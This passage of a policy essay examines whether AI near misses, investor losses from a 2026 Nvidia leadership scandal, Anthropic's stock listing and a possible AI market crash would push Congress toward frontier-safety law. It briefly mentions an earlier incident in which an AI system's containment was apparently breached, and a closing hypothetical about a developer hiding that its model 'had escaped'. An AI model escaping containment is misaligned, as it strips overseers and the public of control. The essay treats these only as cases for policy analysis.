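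The discussion below her essay raises a problem that preparation may not solve. In the remarks on Sydney quoted there, Gwern also points out that nothing terrible happens in a near miss, by definition, so people can always conclude that the danger was exaggerated. After several near misses, people get used to them, and engineers and managers ignore the one that matters. Jake Williams, a security researcher whom Kahn and Forlini interviewed, came close to that conclusion when he suspected that OpenAI's own controls had failed and doubted its claim that the system was "highly isolated".

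Yet there is a case for regulation even if Williams's explanation is right. The public would want someone to test the models if they were dangerous, and to inspect OpenAI's laboratory if the problem was merely poor containment. Outside audits would do both. The reforms after Three Mile Island likewise made sense under more than one explanation of the accident. A harmless event is easiest to dismiss when the proposed remedy depends on one disputed account of it, as a ban on superintelligence does.

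Other participants put more weight on timing. Stefan Torges, in another comment on Elmore's essay, compares near misses to the shocks that political scientists use to explain sudden changes in policy. He cites the release of ChatGPT, which set off a burst of policymaking, though little of it lasted. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that ambiguous incidents in particular need preparation, and that almost nobody is preparing for them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, told Kahn and Forlini that the break-in might not lead to regulation by itself, but came only months after Anthropic's Mythos had alarmed officials. That agrees with DeLeo and colleagues' finding about single events, and by their standard, five months is too soon to draw conclusions from the lack of a statute.

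*Will there be warning shots?*, an article on the website If Anyone Builds It, contrasts aeroplane crashes, after which engineers can usually work out what failed and fix it, with AI systems that behave in ways nobody predicted. The difference matters for legislators too. The Kemeny Commission could recommend particular changes because it knew what had gone wrong at Three Mile Island. If nobody can explain why a model behaved as it did, legislators may have to settle for containment and disclosure, which is roughly what the bills of 2026 proposed.

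Anton Leicht worries instead that attention itself can do damage. In *Seductive Salience*, written before the break-ins, he predicted that politicians would attach AI to causes they already had. Sanders, a lifelong critic of large corporations, would attack AI companies as another example of corporate power, and Hawley would treat them as he had treated social media. Leicht therefore advised people who want precise rules on frontier AI to negotiate them quietly, and to prepare versions that politicians could adopt once the public took an interest.

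Events since July partly support Leicht. The exit poll combined frontier AI with data centres, Casar moved from calling for audits to calling for a ban within seven weeks, and the most popular proposal, an off switch, may not cover the incident its sponsors cited. But Trahan's outline became more detailed as attention grew, and it kept the audits and incident reports that she and Obernolte had worked out in the spring. Those provisions came from quiet negotiation, as Leicht would expect, though it had not got them a hearing.

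Leicht also observes that public attention is much better at stopping things than at passing complicated laws, because people who oppose a measure do not have to agree on a replacement. The record on preemption supports this. Parents, artists, governors and people who fear extinction helped defeat the freeze on state laws in 2025, but they have never had to agree on what a federal frontier-safety law should contain. By November 2026, the sponsors of the leading House bill no longer agreed on whether stronger state laws should survive.

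## Investor losses: Nvidia's leadership crisis and AI companies on the stock market

The break-ins of 2026 cost hardly anyone money. But in November, a scandal at Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips, helped reduce the value of shares that many American retirement savers own through a fund by about $1 trillion. On paper, that was several times the combined losses of Enron's and WorldCom's shareholders. Congress reacted within weeks, but mainly to stop chips from reaching China.

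### Huang's resignation and return

On 29 October *The New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of Megaspeed was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive. Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer, already faced allegations that it had helped China get restricted chips. On 8 November Huang admitted to staff that he had been unfaithful to his wife, and the board opened an inquiry into whether foreign intelligence had targeted him. Three days later, according to IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Stock Plunges More Than 10% After Jensen Huang Resigns*, the *Times* reported a second relationship, with an executive who worked under him. He resigned on 12 November.

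The espionage claim is unproven, and China denies it. Megaspeed says its business is lawful, but the Justice Department is criminally investigating it. Huang wrote in his prepared Senate testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that he never gave the woman sensitive or confidential information and did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips. The Justice Department has also subpoenaed Nvidia, but KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) cites a source who said investigators do not view Nvidia as a target.

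Nvidia's board announced on 17 November that it did not intend to reinstate Huang. Five days later it voted unanimously to bring him back, after President Trump and Vice President Vance had pressed for his return. According to NPR's *Nvidia's board of directors brings Jensen Huang back as CEO* (2026), the directors said senior officials had convinced them that he posed no risk to national security. Observer's *Why Nvidia’s Board Reversed Course and Brought Jensen Huang Back as CEO* (2026) reports that more than 200,000 people had signed an open letter supporting him, about 10,000 of them Nvidia employees by the organisers' count. An analyst compared the episode to Sam Altman's brief removal from OpenAI. In both cases, employees who held shares campaigned for a chief executive rather than for a law.

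### Where the trillion dollars went

| Date in 2026 | Event | Nvidia's approximate market value |
|---|---|---|
| Early October | Record share price | $5.8 trillion |
| Late October | First report about Huang | $4.5 trillion |
| 11 November | Last close before he resigned | $4.2 trillion |
| 20 November | Last close before the board reversed itself | $3.1 trillion |
| 23 November | Nvidia announces his return | $4.1 trillion |

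Nvidia lost $1.04 trillion in market value between 11 and 20 November, according to Minval Politika's *Nvidia лишилась триллиона долларов после ухода Хуанга*, which cites *Business Insider*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The AI boom helped lift retirement accounts*, reports that the shares rose 31% in a single day on Huang's return, adding about $950 billion, though they were falling again two days later. The rebound reversed about nine tenths of the loss for investors who had kept their shares, but not for those who had sold before it.

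The company had lost more than that before the public heard about Huang. Its value fell by roughly $1.3 trillion during October, as investors lost patience with how much its largest customers were spending on AI. The Straits Times' *Nvidia market value sinks below US$4 trillion after CEO Jensen Huang resigns* also mentions the midterm elections, in which many voters showed they did not want data centres near their homes. On 3 December the company was still worth over a trillion dollars less than at its peak, and the scandal accounts for little of that gap.

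Fakti's *Nvidia loses $490 billion after Huang’s resignation* reports that Huang, who owns about 3.6% of Nvidia, lost nearly $18 billion in less than a week, but he is hardly the kind of victim who drives reform. Most of the savers who lost money held Nvidia through index funds, which buy every company in an index in proportion to its size. Infobae's *La caída de Nvidia puede reducir los ahorros para la jubilación* (2026) reports that 97% of retirement plans offer such funds and that Nvidia made up 6% to 8% of the S&P 500. Leonard Gilroy of the Reason Foundation, a think tank, estimated that the average saver had 3% to 5% of a retirement account in Nvidia. Public pension funds had about 2.5% of their assets in the company.

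These savers were even less concentrated than Enron's outside shareholders, and some of them did not lose at all. In the week that Huang resigned, the S&P 500 rose by 2.9%, so a worker with a broad index fund could have gained money despite the largest corporate scandal in years. Without Nvidia, the index would have risen by 3.8%. Shares in AMD, a rival that investors expected to profit from the turmoil, rose by around 30%.

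### What lawmakers asked for

The Senate Banking Committee, which wrote the stricter version of Sarbanes–Oxley in 2002, questioned Huang on 3 December at a public hearing titled *Protecting America’s AI Advantage: Oversight of U.S. Export Controls*. Tim Scott, its Republican chairman, told Huang he could join "the cleanup crew or the cover-up crew" if national security had been jeopardised. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused him of lying to investors, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*. But she also called the affair a national security and corruption scandal, and the remedies she promoted that day were limits on exports.

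Huang told the senators he believed that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. He denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, and said he had not volunteered information about his affairs to the board. Members of two House committees had questioned him in private on 1 December, and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, the next day. The lawmakers said afterwards that Teter had contradicted Huang. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Huang of "willful blindness". The hearings produced no admission that Nvidia had broken the law. The House Intelligence Committee asked Huang to a classified session on 9 December, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was due to testify to the Senate committee in private on 17 December.

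Lau and colleagues report that Democrats intend to continue the inquiries when they take over Congress in January. Democrats and their allies also want to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents, so an investigation that began with chips may extend to model developers.

Shareholders filed a class action in a federal court in California, alleging that Nvidia and Huang had inflated the share price by not disclosing his relationship. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, subpoenaed Nvidia on 19 November about whether its chips or confidential information had reached China and what it had told investors. Both actions relied on existing law. No bill on directors' duties seems to have followed, although a board had just reversed itself under pressure from a president. Nvidia itself appointed its first separate chair, created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president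 of global intelligence, and set up a board committee on national security and exports.

### The chip provisions in the defence bill

The scandal did help three export bills that lawmakers had drafted months earlier. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Scott agreed on 3 December, shortly before the hearing, to include them in the annual defence bill. The bills needed approval from the leaders and committee chairs, and Scott was the last to give it.

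- The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line for at least 18 months, and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of such chips in other countries. Lau and colleagues had described the ban in a November version as permanent.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad.
- The Match Act would tighten limits on the machines that make chips. Negotiators softened it, so that foreign suppliers could still service restricted machines in China with American permission.

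None of this was law on 4 December. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, as they have done every year for half a century, and the White House could ask for changes.

A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had persuaded Congress to drop a related measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the previous defence bill. Its sponsor, the Republican senator Jim Banks, is also behind the AI Overwatch Act. This resembles the revival of Arthur Levitt's rule on auditors after Enron. The comparison with 2025 is less straightforward, because newspapers and a House committee had since published details of the government's chip approvals. Licensing records released on 19 November showed that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by May.

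The executive branch moved faster. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule that requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. The rule took effect three days later.

### National security without losers

The argument from Enron predicts that Congress will restrain an industry only after people have suffered heavy losses. In November 2026, members of Congress could have pointed to a trillion dollars of investor losses, but they talked mostly about China. The harm they feared was spread across the whole country and was partly a prediction about what China might do with the chips. Frank Church and William Proxmire had made a similar argument about foreign bribes. In both cases, national security concerns helped legislation prompted by a corporate scandal advance far in Congress without ruined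 constituents, although the chip bills have not become law.

Nvidia's shareholders would have been awkward victims to cite in a case for reform. Huang's return helped them most, and the board justified it as serving stockholders' interests. Export controls could reduce Nvidia's future sales, although the company has told shareholders to expect no revenue from China for now. If Congress had legislated to protect the people who lost money that month, it might have made chief executives harder to remove.

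The appeal to national security is also of limited use for AI safety. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, complained that Nvidia had "endangered America's lead in the AI race", but people who oppose slowing down American developers worry about the same lead. National security and AI safety can also diverge, as they did in the November rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule tightened controls on chips but formally removed a Biden-era control on exporting the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most advanced models. The administration had already said that it would not enforce the older rule. A frontier-safety law would have to limit what American companies do at home, and so far the fear of China has been a better argument for limiting what they sell abroad.

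### AI developers go public

Nvidia only supplies the developers. Until recently, most Americans could not buy shares in OpenAI or Anthropic, so a failure at either would have hurt mainly its staff and a small number of wealthy investors. That changed for Anthropic on 19 November, when its shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that the company set aside up to 20% of the shares for individual investors, which would be about $16 billion worth.

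The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) calls Anthropic the first frontier AI company to be publicly traded. That is true only among companies that focus mainly on AI, since Google's parent, Alphabet, has been public for two decades and SpaceX, which makes both rockets and AI models, listed in June. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, closed at just over $97 and later fell below the offer price. By 3 December they were 45% above it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

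OpenAI is further from a listing. Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the company filed for one in June and had hoped to complete it in 2026, but now plans to list in the first half of 2027. It was struggling to raise up to $20 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after seeking $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more in September. Its operating loss in the latest quarter was about $13.5 billion, compared with $567 million at Anthropic. UDN's *傳OpenAI募資受阻 IPO延至明年上半年* adds that the filing was confidential, so ordinary investors cannot yet read it.

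### What a listed developer has to disclose

A company that sells shares to the public must publish a prospectus and then regular reports with audited accounts. It must also comply with Sarbanes–Oxley, so Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, will have to certify its accounts, and the Act's rules on audit committees and whistleblowers will apply. Anthropic is far too big to use the exemptions that Congress gave smaller newly listed companies in 2012. Its revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, compared with $2.5 billion a year earlier, according to the updated prospectus cited in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026).

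These duties concern material information, which is roughly anything a reasonable investor would consider important in deciding whether to buy or sell. A safety failure that might drive away Anthropic's largest customers would be material, but a danger to outsiders that was unlikely to affect revenue might not be, however many people it threatened. A company can also protect itself by listing a risk, such as an AI catastrophe, in its prospectus, because investors cannot easily complain later that they weren't told.

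Still, a listing gives a company's safety promises a legal weight they lacked before. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Amodei wrote on the day of the listing that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to train and release its models and would "not bend to either business or political pressure". If Anthropic secretly did the opposite and its share price fell when this came out, shareholders could sue. They might well lose, since American courts often dismiss broad assurances as too vague for investors to rely on. A false statement about a particular test would support a much stronger claim. An employee who exposed such a statement might also have the federal protection that Daniel Kokotajlo lacked at OpenAI, if the complaint was about deceiving investors.

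Moran mentions a lawsuit in which a coalition of advocacy groups alleges that Anthropic and other developers knowingly built models capable of causing catastrophic harm. Shareholders can document their losses with brokerage statements, but these groups will probably have trouble showing a court what they have already lost.

### What a fall in AI shares would cost a household

Savers can depend on AI without buying shares in Anthropic or Nvidia. By late November, ten companies made up 39% of the value of the S&P 500, and the five largest, all technology companies, made up 29%. Nearly two thirds of the people with 401(k) accounts at Fidelity, a large provider, keep their whole account in a target-date fund, which shifts from shares towards bonds as they approach retirement. Because the fund chooses the investments, few of these savers probably decided to invest in AI.

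The average baby boomer at Fidelity has about $260,000 in a 401(k), according to Mint's *Nvidia stock plunge threatens US retirement savings*. Infobae gives two other figures needed for a rough estimate. Gilroy puts about 70% of 401(k) money in shares, and Axios calculated that about 40% of the S&P 500 is tied to the growth of AI. Suppose that a household has one such account, that its shares mirror the index, and that AI shares lose half their value while everything else holds steady:

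$260,000 × 0.70 × 0.40 × 0.50 = $36,400

The household would lose 14% of the account. So an AI crash could cost millions of households sums of the same order as the roughly $50,000 that each member of Enron's retirement plan lost, but it would ruin few of those households. The estimate is crude because a crash would probably pull down other shares too, while a few very large accounts make the average much larger than a typical account.

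A fall like this would not be evidence of fraud, and securities law compensates investors only for deception. A saver whose fund falls because data centres earned less than people hoped has nobody to sue. Even if a company did hide something, investors have to separate the loss caused by the deception from losses with other causes. That will be difficult in the case against Nvidia, because the shares had been falling for weeks before the first report and rebounded when Huang returned. American law also limits damages using the average share price in the 90 days after the truth comes out, so a quick recovery reduces what investors can claim.

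Whether investors lost their money to fraud may matter less to voters than to judges. Many of the investors who pressed Congress in 2002 had not lost theirs to fraud either, but they could blame WorldCom. After an AI crash, lawmakers would need a similar culprit, and some company would probably be found to have falsified its accounts, since false accounts tend to stay hidden during a boom until the money runs out.

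### Law after an AI crash

In *After the AI Crash*, a paper from a policy institute at Vanderbilt University, Asad Ramzanali (2026) argues that lawmakers should prepare for such a crash now. Ramzanali, who directs the institute's work on AI, expects that Congress would otherwise rush, and that broad reforms, which take time to work out, would lose out to quick ones. His argument matches Kingdon's advice to prepare before a policy window opens, although nobody knows when a crash would come.

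Ramzanali distinguishes a crash confined to the AI sector from a general crisis like that of 2008. The first might resemble the end of the internet boom in 2000, after which seven in ten 401(k) accounts lost at least a fifth of their value. He cites an estimate that a fall on that scale could now destroy over $20 trillion of American household wealth. Losses could spread beyond the sector because AI companies have borrowed heavily through private lenders, who often invest money from pensions and life insurance. AI companies also own stakes in one another. A chip maker may invest in a developer that uses the money to buy its chips, so trouble at one company can spread to the other. Anthropic's listing added an example of these ties. Nvidia, AMD, Google and four other technology companies put $26 billion into its shares in a separate sale, and Anthropic has promised to spend nearly $900 billion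 on computing with partners that include Google.

Part of his case, published in March, is now out of date. He contrasted trillions of dollars in planned investment with the $4 billion that Anthropic earned in 2025 and projections that it would not make a profit before 2029. Anthropic's revenue has since grown many times over, and its operating losses are small for its size. But OpenAI still loses billions of dollars every quarter, and investors' nervousness in November suggests that many of them share his doubt that the spending will pay off.

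Ramzanali's eight groups of proposals go well beyond protecting investors. Congress would restrict the financing that caused the crash and have fraud prosecuted, but it would also turn abandoned data centres into a public cloud computing service, pay for public-interest AI research and expand unemployment insurance. He wants to separate AI developers from data centre owners, a proposal modelled on the Glass–Steagall Act of 1933, which separated ordinary banks from investment banks after the crash of 1929. He would also regulate some digital services as utilities, create an agency for AI and digital markets, and ban business models based on surveillance.

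The precedent of 1933 supports Ramzanali because it shows that Congress can restructure an industry after a crash, not just require more disclosure. Yet even Glass–Steagall dealt with a financial danger, the loss of bank deposits. None of Ramzanali's eight headings mentions dangerous capabilities or testing before release. His proposed agency could address both, but people who had lost retirement savings would have no particular reason to ask it to.

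This objection is stronger because in 2002 Congress helped investors in general long before it helped Enron's workers. After an AI crash, Congress would most likely address hidden debts, companies that invest in their own customers, and how developers report revenue. Better accounts might show that a developer was in financial trouble, but they would not show whether its models could help someone make a weapon.

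A crash might still help a safety law by weakening its opponents. It would leave the industry with less of the money, jobs and public sympathy that Callander sees as sources of political strength. But legislators would also want to save the remaining jobs, and Ramzanali expects companies short of cash to cut research. He does not say whether that would include safety research, but it earns little and would be easy to cut. Some people would also conclude that the warnings about AI had been part of the hype.

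The objection would be weakest if a safety failure caused the crash. Suppose a listed developer had hidden the fact that one of its models had escaped, and its shares collapsed when the public found out. Its employees would resemble Enron's, with their jobs and much of their wealth in one company. They might also be unable to sell, since staff at newly listed companies usually have to hold their shares for some months. Investors would want a law requiring executives to vouch for their safety reports, as they already do for their accounts, and that law would also protect everyone else. It would work best for dangers that threaten a company's value early, and less well for a model that could help someone make a pathogen, which might be profitable until somebody used it to do so.
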